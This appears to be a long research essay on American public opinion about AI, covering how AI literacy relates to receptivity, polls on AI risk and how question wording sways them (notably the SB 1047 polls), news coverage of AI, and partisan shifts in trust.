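Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. Someone who assumes that judging a joke takes a sense of humour may be awed when a machine does it, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. Lower scorers did agree more that AI "seems magical" or "seems like wizardry". If this explanation is right, the effect should vanish for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the final study, the team randomly assigned 1,006 people to judge either tasks that seem to need human qualities or tasks that don't. For the second kind, the link reversed, and people who knew more were keener on AI.

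People can want to use AI while believing it could do harm. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on a test about AI were more afraid of what it would do to humanity and thought it less capable, yet were slightly more receptive to using it. Their views did not fit a single narrative, either reassuring or frightening. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, low scorers cared less about the risks. The two tests measured different things, since one asked what AI can already do and the other covered broader skills in understanding and using it.

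That study is also the closest of Tully and colleagues' individual-level studies to measuring trust. One of its four questions was whether people trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. The published statistics (t = −2.25, with 998 degrees of freedom) imply a very small correlation between literacy and receptivity:

−2.25 / √(2.25² + 998) ≈ −0.07

Squaring this correlation shows that literacy accounted for about half a percent of the variation in people's answers. In the study of recipes and funny stories, the same calculation gives a correlation of −0.32, or about 10% of the variation. Literacy therefore helps somewhat in predicting who wants AI to write funny stories, but is almost no help in predicting who is receptive to AI in general.

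Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, narrowed the claim further by reanalysing one of the seven studies, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. People with lower AI literacy used these tools more overall, but mainly because of less common products such as image generators and meditation apps. For these products, the estimated chance of never having used a given tool was 50% among people with very low literacy and 82% among those with very high literacy. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the figures were 27% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the original paper's statistical controls, people with lower AI literacy used writing assistants significantly more often, so the result for these best-known tools depends on the method of analysis.

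Other evidence suggests that people who know more about AI also trust it more. In the late 2024 Rutgers survey, 29% of people with graduate degrees scored as highly knowledgeable, compared with 20% of those without a college degree. Graduate degree holders were also more confident that AI would act in the public interest (60%, compared with 47% of all respondents). These are group figures, so they don't show that the individuals who knew more were the ones who trusted AI more. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that people who are familiar with a particular use of AI tend to view it more favourably, but describes the evidence on AI literacy as "nuanced".

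In the Wisconsin survey, 48% to 49% of people at every level of schooling rated AI as very or extremely risky for society. But support for industry funding of AI research rose with education, from 39% among people with no more than high school to 61% among graduates of four-year colleges. Education is only a rough stand-in for knowledge of AI, but these figures suggest that people can be equally worried about AI and still disagree about whether companies should fund research on it.

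### What else could produce these links

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to know more or less about AI, so the correlations they found don't show that ignorance causes trust. People's trust in AI could instead affect how much they learn about it. Someone who distrusts AI has a reason to read about it, while an enthusiast may spend that time using it. Age, income or occupation could also affect both what people know and what they want.

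Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI specialists had publics less receptive to AI, but these countries also tended to be richer and better educated. Once the team controlled for human development, a measure based on life expectancy, schooling and income, the estimated effect fell by about 40%. The specialists who raised a country's literacy score were also a tiny share of the people polled about their attitudes.

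The sense of magic raises a similar doubt. The team measured how magical AI seemed to people but didn't experimentally change it, so people may call AI magical because they already love using it.

Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern. People who click at random do badly on any test, and their ratings average near the middle of the scale. If attentive people mostly want a human to tell jokes and a computer to do calculations, random clickers would look unusually keen on AI for jokes and unusually wary of it for calculations, which resembles the reversal in the final study. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, and 42% of participants in the student study failed one. The link remained significant without those students, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

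### Knowing how AI works and judging its risks

Someone could get a perfect score on these tests and still not know how dangerous AI is. Most people in the Searchlight survey missed the fact that a language model produces text by predicting the next words. Of two people who understand this, one may conclude that a text predictor can't threaten anybody, and the other that nobody can be sure what it will do, since no programmer wrote the rules it follows. They disagree about how capable such systems will become, whether training could give them harmful goals and how careful the companies will be, and knowing about word prediction doesn't answer those questions. LeCun and Bengio know the mechanism as well as anyone, but they took opposite sides.

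Some knowledge does help with particular risks. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs to know that a fluent answer can be false, but not why. Knowing a company's record is more useful for judging its promise that its next model will be safe, so a survey of how well people can judge AI risk should also ask what they know about companies' records.

People's attitudes to science may predict their hopes for AI better than their education does. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by their regard for science as an institution, a measure that combined trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to give scientists a say in public decisions and belief that science benefits society. Of those with the highest regard, 37% expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society, compared with 18% of those with the lowest. The gap between the most and least educated was only seven points.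 Part of the larger gap is to be expected, because people who think science generally does good will tend to think the same of AI. People with high and low regard for science differed much less on risk, with 48% of the highest group and 53% of the lowest seeing AI as very or extremely risky.

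## Polls on AI risk

Many people who can't explain how a chatbot produces its answers still have opinions about how AI will affect society, and in the United States those opinions are mostly negative. This counts against one version of the claim about complexity, that people who don't understand AI believe companies' assurances that all will be well. Polls are much less informative about how people became worried.

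### More worry than enthusiasm

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for the research site Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, and in each, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Gallup's survey, only 9% were positive. The table shows the other four, including the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) summarises the Ipsos poll.

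| Survey (2026) | What people judged | Negative | In the middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | AI's growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June to July | Its effect on the country over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Its effect on their day-to-day lives | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Whether it is good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

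These questions differ too much to compare the percentages directly, but pollsters who ask nearly the same question get similar results. In a February Pew Research Center poll, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, close to Annenberg's figures. Strong feelings are also mostly negative. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

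Pew has the longest record. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 (38%) and 2023 (52%), soon after ChatGPT appeared. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, referring to "computer programs" and giving a short definition, but that can't easily explain a jump two years later.

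The overall share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but only because age groups have moved in opposite directions. It rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Whatever Americans have heard about AI since 2023 has not shifted all age groups' views in the same direction.

People also distinguish between uses of AI. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm. For privacy and data security, 6% expected a good effect and 69% a bad one. People who had simply absorbed the idea that AI is good, or that it is bad, would have less reason to answer so differently. But they could have picked up a hopeful story about medicine and a gloomy one about privacy without examining either.

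### Survival, misuse and speed

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a September survey that followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. In it, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% had little or no concern. Roser fairly interprets this as 73% believing that there is such a risk. But a person who put the risk at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so the figure doesn't show that most Americans accept the default narrative that AI is likely to destroy humanity.

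When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The question forced a choice, so the 33% doesn't include everyone who worries about AI acting by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own.

Support for safety rules is broad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were against. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 27% found the pace about right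 and 8% too slow. About eight in ten in that poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported much higher support for stopping, with just under two thirds of Americans favouring an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The questions were worded differently and asked a year apart, but the results need not conflict. Someone who would rather slow development than stop it may still support a pause when the pollster offers no milder option.

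### Distrust of the people in charge

Polls show little trust in AI companies, which suggests that people are not deferring to them. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had not much trust, or none at all, in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% had a lot. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, and that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, up from 62%. Gallup (2026), which asks about businesses in general, found that 27% trusted them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above 2023 and 2024.

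Many people who doubt the government still want it to do more to regulate AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said it had done too little and 8% said too much. In March, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% thought businesses weren't doing enough to be open about their use of it. These opinions are consistent if people want rules but doubt that officials will write good ones.

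Trust in a speaker is one thing and belief in a particular statement another. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides from a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, comes closer to measuring belief. In March 2026, the firm asked 2,716 people how far they trusted two claims by leaders in government and the technology industry:

| Claim | Trust it | Distrust it |
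|---|---|---|
| AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone | 36% | 56% |
| AI will not cause widespread job losses | 26% | 67% |

Respondents may have been reacting to the leaders more than to the claims. But McClain and Park report a similar result for a question that mentioned no leaders, with 71% expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expecting more. If "new technology always creates new jobs" is a default narrative, very few people accept it in the case of AI.

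The narrative about winning the AI race has only slightly more support. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as highly important. More people seem to accept the idea that nobody can stop AI. Most people in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI to arrive, although nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

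These polls are strong evidence against the idea that Americans accept a reassuring account from the industry, but they don't show that Americans have scrutinised it. A person can distrust AI companies because of something the companies did, or because they distrust every large company. In a Blue Rose survey from December 2025, 64% agreed that America is "rigged for the elite", and someone who believes that could distrust AI companies without knowing anything about AI. Pollsters could learn more by asking about each company separately. If people trusted companies with poor safety records less, their distrust would depend partly on evidence.

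People can also pick up alarm about AI from others or from films. Theusch mentioned *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. The industry is also divided, and some heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. A worried respondent may be deferring to them, to their critics or to a film, and would give Quinnipiac the same answer in each case.

All of these polls surveyed Americans, so results might differ in other countries. A country where most people welcome AI would be a better place to look for people accepting reassuring accounts of it. Even there, researchers would have to separate the influence of those accounts from that of good experiences with the technology.

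### What the answer options do

A middle option changes how lopsided opinion looks. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited", and among respondents who don't choose it, the concerned outnumber the excited by almost six to one. Ipsos offered no middle option, and "bad" beat "good" by less than 1.4 to one. The people in the middle may lean towards optimism. In Annenberg's survey, 43% said that AI's effects would be equally good and bad or that they weren't sure. If Annenberg and Ipsos were measuring the same attitude, removing the middle would have added 24 points to the positive side (from 18% to 42%) and 18 to the negative side (from 39% to 57%). The questions differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Pew's ratio exaggerates how one-sided Americans' views are.

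Enough people have mixed feelings to make the middle option a meaningful answer. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% of people in Quinnipiac's March poll were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited. The poll asked about concern and excitement separately, and the two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people were both, as Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts.

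Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, can inflate support for regulation. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll were responding to a single proposal. Rutgers University reports a poll in which people had to choose between two policies, and 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% is the safer estimate of how many people put caution first, although agreement bias probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the polls, because strict regulation goes further than independent standards.

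Opt-in panels, which anyone may join, bring further errors. Roser gives what he calls an appalling example: in an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a probability sample, 3% did. Careless respondents can produce errors like this. Suppose 10% of a panel click "yes" or "no" at random. A view that 3% of people hold will then appear to have:

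0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%

Opt-in panels are most misleading about rare opinions. They can more than double the apparent support for a rare view, while a view that 64% of people hold will appear to have 62.6% support. Most opinions about AI risk are not rare. YouGov (2026), which used an opt-in panel, found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Probability samples gave almost the same result, at 63% for Pew and 64% for AP-NORC.

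### Opinions made up on the spot

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse raised a more basic doubt about polls. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers in one interview barely predicted their answers in the next. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have been more weakly related over four years than over two, but the relationship was about the same. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on such issues, while many others had no opinion and answered more or less at random.

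Annenberg's surveys allow a similar check for AI, because 1,241 people took part in both February–March and June–July 2026. The correlation between their earlier and later answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. If everyone either never changed their answer or picked one at random each time, this correlation would mean that roughly 64% were in the first group. Most people are probably somewhere in between, with a general leaning that they express a little differently each time.

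The correlation for how often people said they had used AI in the past month was 0.66. Opinions about the future of AI were about as stable as these reports of a habit, so most of the opinions can't have been random. But the test covered only four months, compared with Converse's two years, and the 0.64 excludes people who answered "not sure". Stable answers also don't show that people scrutinized their opinions, since someone could repeat the same slogan in March and July.

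More specific opinions can shift quickly. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same. Many people may have only just started to think about data centres.

The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tries to get past people's first reactions by briefing them. In its questionnaire, it told respondents that some AI experts fear highly autonomous programs that humans could not control, and that other experts disagree. The results therefore describe what the public might think if it were better informed, which can differ from what voters think now.

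### One bill, two majorities

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), from 2024, shows how much a description can sway people who know little about a subject. The bill would have required companies to make safety plans for the next generation of AI models, to prevent mass damage or casualties. According to The American Prospect, it would have covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which was above the estimated cost of any model known at the time. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of industry best practice if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. People described the bill as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

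Supporters and opponents of the bill both had polls in their favor. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which found 77% support. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used almost the same description of the bill with voters nationwide and found 78% support. On the opposing side, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 28% of likely voters in that poll supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

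The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, then agreed on poll wording with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI published the result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| | Sponsors' wording | Opponents' wording | Agreed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies developing the most powerful AI systems | Small startup companies | Developers of large AI models |
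| What they must do | Test for safety risks and add reasonable safeguards | Carry out orders from state bureaucrats | Follow safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance |
| Penalty | The attorney general could hold them accountable | Possibly tens of millions of dollars in fines | The attorney general could bring civil actions |
| Dangers mentioned | Financial disruption, power cuts, biological weapons | Companies leaving with jobs and investment | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also harm to open-source AI and more concentrated power |
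| Support | 78% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 12% | 46% | 25% |

Sampling error can't explain a 50-point gap between polls that each had a margin of error of about three points. The pollsters didn't randomly assign the wordings, and they surveyed different groups of voters in different months, but those differences in voters and timing also seem too small to explain the gap.

Both camps left out the other side's arguments, but the opponents' wording was worse because it also misdescribed the bill. A small startup is unlikely to have spent $100 million training one model. Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision had told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied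 that the wording came from the bill's text on penalties. Under the agreed wording, which is the best guide, support was about two and a half times opposition.

Many Californians had no firm view on SB 1047. In July, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) presented both sides' arguments to 1,000 people, and 59% supported the bill. When AIPI later asked the same people how their state legislators should vote, only 47% said for the bill and 38% weren't sure. On whether Newsom should sign it, 52% said yes, 14% said no and 34% weren't sure. Economic Security Project Action also asked about signing, without a "not sure" option, and 80% were for and 20% against. The balance was nearly the same in AIPI's survey, where 79% of those who took a side were for signing, but omitting "not sure" hid the third of people who were undecided.

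Respondents relied on the description in front of them, but they had little reason to expect a pollster to mislead them. If a bill did fine small startups for disobeying bureaucrats, opposing it would be sensible. Even after reading a description written against the bill, fewer than half the respondents opposed it. For these reasons, the episode does not prove that people accept whatever they read about AI.

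### The dispute over Blue Rose

The argument in 2026 over Blue Rose's slides was more about the choices a pollster offers than about false descriptions. The firm argues that Americans see the cost of living and AI as a single threat, in which a system that already favours the wealthy uses a new technology against them. It says they care less about whether AI is good or bad than about who is looking out for them. In its March survey of 6,594 people, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses due to AI. For helping people who lose their jobs, 54% preferred that the government create new ones and 17% preferred direct payments. Blue Rose concludes that voters want protection but don't want the government to run the industry or hand out cheques.

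ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda*, by a think tank that favours faster innovation, calls the slides a Democratic messaging document disguised as research. Its main complaint concerns this question about the government's priorities:

| Option | Chose it |
|---|---|
| Help workers who lose their jobs to AI by funding new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limits tech companies' profits | 58% |
| Give tech companies incentives to innovate so that America outcompetes the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs | 20% |
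| Not sure | 22% |

ITIF calls this a false choice, because new technology can raise living standards broadly and workers need not lose when companies gain. Blue Rose could answer that its question states a downside for each option, which is more than many pollsters do. But the downsides are unequal, because companies bear the first, while respondents or their neighbours might bear the second. The question also offers no option to people who want both innovation and help for workers. ITIF is right that the 58% shows little about what people would choose if they could have some of each.

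Two of ITIF's other complaints are weaker. ITIF argues that Blue Rose primed respondents by presenting the economy as rigged before measuring their opinions. But according to the slides, the question about a rigged America comes from the December survey and the question about priorities comes from the March survey. The phrase about stacking the deck appears in a summary for readers, and nothing in the slides indicates that respondents saw it before answering.

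ITIF also accuses the firm of burying its most balanced result, that 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's future development, and leading with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF doesn't mention another result on that slide, that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, with 29% "not sure". Annenberg's probability sample also found 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. So Blue Rose doesn't seem to have manufactured the pessimism, and the even split that ITIF treats as the true state of opinion depends on how the firm asked the question.

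Neither side discussed a stranger result from the March survey. In it, 52% of respondents were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second figure should not be higher, because the first question covers job losses from any cause, including AI. Mentioning AI apparently brought a worry to mind that the general question did not. Zaller and Feldman think many survey answers come about this way.

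ITIF's strongest point is about the final slide, which contains the script of a political advertisement claiming that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says this figure is nowhere near mainstream estimates. For the slide, Blue Rose combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos to estimate how much videos on various topics increase support for Democrats. Such experiments can show which messages persuade voters, but not what voters thought beforehand. Testing a version of the advertisement with a figure of 10% would help show whether viewers notice an implausible number.

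*Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a policy paper from Economic Security Project, cites the 58% as the share of voters who agree that helping displaced workers should be the government's "top priority". Blue Rose had asked which of two priorities was more important, and the paper's sentence leaves out the other one.

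## News coverage, party cues and public attention

Polls record what people think about AI, but not where they got those views. If a default narrative exists, people most likely get it from the news and from politicians they already support. Researchers can measure what reporters write and whom they quote, then compare the results with polls. But they can't control who reads what, so any correlation they find could have another cause.

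### Who speaks in AI news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018), an Oxford study of eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets, concluded that companies largely set the terms of the coverage. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives, six times as many as relied on government sources. Reporters often presented AI as the solution to a public problem and rarely asked whether something else would work better.

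American newspapers followed a similar pattern a few years later. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Reporters quoted somebody from a company in 75% of the articles, a politician or official in 17% and an activist in 4%. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37%. The balance depended heavily on whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, such as its sellers or university researchers developing it.

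| Whom reporters quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The choice of story may determine both whom reporters quote and how favourable the article is, so a favourable article that quotes developers doesn't show that they persuaded the reporter. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. Some reporters also added criticism of their own. Because of this, 38% of New York Times articles that quoted only interested parties still stressed the drawbacks, compared with 7% at The Wall Street Journal.

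Grand promises about AI were rare in all three newspapers, and articles about AI falling short of expectations were more common. Five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A regular reader would have thought of AI as a useful but flawed everyday technology, which is close to the narrative that AI is only a tool.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found much the same in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. Business people and scientists featured prominently, most articles concerned progress or economic effects, and the positions taken on AI were mostly favourable. Ethical questions came up much less often.

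ChatGPT brought far more coverage of AI, but industry remained prominent in it. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from early 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive and 32% as neutral, though a favourable tone is to be expected in business stories. Reuters Institute's research review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, but also notes many sensational stories about killer robots and existential risk.

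Fringe websites publish very little of Europe's online coverage of generative AI. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counted 293,729 mainstream articles on the subject in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, and 4,813 from sites that fact-checkers regard as frequent sources of false information, a ratio of about 61 to one. These figures don't measure how many people read the articles, and one false story can spread widely on social media.

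None of this coverage seems to have persuaded Americans that AI is good for them. In 2021, when the big newspapers leaned mildly positive, more Americans were already worried than excited about AI in Pew's polling. If people adopted the account they met most often, more should have been excited than worried. This is probably the best observational evidence against the claim that people accept the prevailing account, but most Americans read none of these three newspapers, and what they saw on television, in films and on their phones may have been much more negative.

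### Indexing and agenda-setting

The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that reporters "index" the news to the range of official debate, reporting views held by people with power in government and mostly ignoring those that nobody in government holds. His example was coverage of American aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, in which critical voices faded once Congress stopped resisting the policy. If reporters index their coverage of AI, the default narrative should come from governments and split when politicians disagree.

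Indexing fits early AI coverage poorly, since officials hardly figured in it. Zai and colleagues describe the debate as event-driven. Journalists have more say over coverage of a product launch or a scandal than over coverage of an election or a parliamentary debate, where institutions largely decide what the news is about. Reporters may instead have indexed their coverage to the industry, whose leaders range from enthusiasts to people who fear catastrophe. That would explain why both reassuring and alarming accounts appeared in the news while activists were almost absent.

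Indexing should describe AI coverage better now that politicians argue about AI, and their arguments could change the tone of that coverage. Among the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied that quoted a politician or official, costs dominated in 63% and benefits in 14%. But those quotes came from the politicians of 2021 and 2022, and an administration that promotes AI also gives reporters favourable quotes from officials.

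Agenda-setting theory holds that the amount of news coverage influences which subjects people think matter, even if it doesn't change which side they take. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and found that the voters ranked the issues in nearly the same order as the news media did.

The timing of AI coverage is consistent with this. The number of AI articles in the three American newspapers peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023, and Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023. But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT during those months, and their own experience may have alarmed them more than the coverage did. Daily search records could help separate these explanations by showing whether people looked up an AI incident before or after it led the news,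 although a search doesn't show whether someone is frightened or just curious.

Coverage also differs in which dangers it puts first. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 of them. In the United States, 37% of these articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31% covered misuse by malicious actors, and 20% covered failures of AI safety. Loss of human agency and excessive reliance on AI came last in all six countries. The researchers then compared American outlets by political leaning:

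| Share of articles that mention the risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37% | 26% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

Besides the differences in percentages, right-leaning and left-leaning outlets covered different concerns within the same category. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets warned of a government that would make AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets warned of far-right propaganda. Under safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about loss of control and the end of humankind, and left-leaning outlets about weak guardrails. These contrasts come from examples the researchers selected, not from a count. The right-leaning group was also small, at roughly 460 articles, and the researchers could collect only articles that were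 free to read.

It is hard to find one prevailing narrative in AI news. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes earlier work that identified four competing narratives: existential risk, the case for speeding AI up, existing harms, and a balance of risks. People who follow a single outlet may hear mostly one of these, so different audiences in the same country could have different default narratives.

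### Predictions presented as certainties

Competing accounts can still share an assumption. In *Creating certainty where there is none* (*Big Data & Society*, 2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat looked for such assumptions in 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They labelled 13 as the work of enthusiasts and 10 as the work of "catastrophists". Five criticised both camps, and three presented several views.

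Enthusiasts and catastrophists both described AI as moving fast along a single timeline towards a known end, which enthusiasts saw as salvation and catastrophists as ruin. Amodei expected human-level AI within two or three years, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expected it within four or five. Yudkowsky wrote that if people go ahead, "everyone will die".

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object to this on democratic grounds. If only one future is possible, voters have nothing to choose between. If that future is also about to arrive, there is no time for slow public deliberation, and decisions pass to those who claim to know what is coming, often the heads of technology companies. The narrative that nobody can stop AI has more support than most of the others, perhaps partly because listeners could pick it up from either camp.

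The argument works better against some of the texts than others. A call to pause AI development, one of the texts the paper quotes, makes sense only if people can stop. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement treats extinction as a risk to reduce, and someone who puts that risk at 5% could sign it. Part of the technical case is also out of date. The paper cites the trouble GPT-4, a 2023 model, had with arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems as a reason to doubt short timelines, but newer models have largely overcome those weaknesses. Fast progress doesn't justify certainty about a date, though, so the complaint about tone still holds.

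The researchers chose the 31 texts for their prominence and did not study readers, so the texts can't show how much of this reached the public or what effect it had.

### When the parties changed places

Zaller's model implies that people take their view of AI from party leaders, and American politics has provided a rough test of this. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. The gap had closed by 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By the summer of 2026, Democrats were warier than Republicans.

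The table compares 2024 with 2026. The first row comes from Rutgers University's National AI Opinion Monitor, and the other two come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 45% | 56% | 56% | 44% |
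| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest hardly changed and stood at 46% in 2026, but the total doesn't show that the two parties moved in different directions. If the whole public had absorbed one account of AI, both parties should have moved the same way.

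Cues from political leaders are an obvious explanation. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Republican leaders then tried twice to stop the states from regulating AI, and when that failed, Trump ordered officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Republicans who followed the president's lead had reason to worry less about AI, while Democrats had reason to worry more.

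But the same pattern could appear if no politician ever mentioned AI, since people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. In Pew's figures on the government's ability to regulate AI, Republicans went from 16 points more distrustful than Democrats to 13 points less, a swing of 29 points. On companies, they went from 1 point more distrustful to 12 points less, a swing of 13. Though the comparison is rough, the larger swing on the government question suggests that control of the White House explains a good part of the pattern. Tech Brew also reports that 54% of Democrats, but only a third of Republicans, trusted the European Union to regulate AI, so people seem to judge regulators partly by which political side they appear to be on.

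The smaller swing in views of companies needs a further explanation. Party cues could account for it, or people may have seen technology executives on good terms with the administration, which would make the companies look like part of the governing side.

Fear for jobs is a weaker explanation. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. That fear may have made some Democrats more anxious, but it can't explain why Republicans became more confident over roughly the same period. Some of the change may also come from people who switched parties, since the polls compare parties rather than follow the same individuals.

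On policy, Republicans have followed their leaders much less. In the Rutgers survey, 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation of AI. Toscano and Stone (2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI. Support for regulation was strong among voters of both parties.

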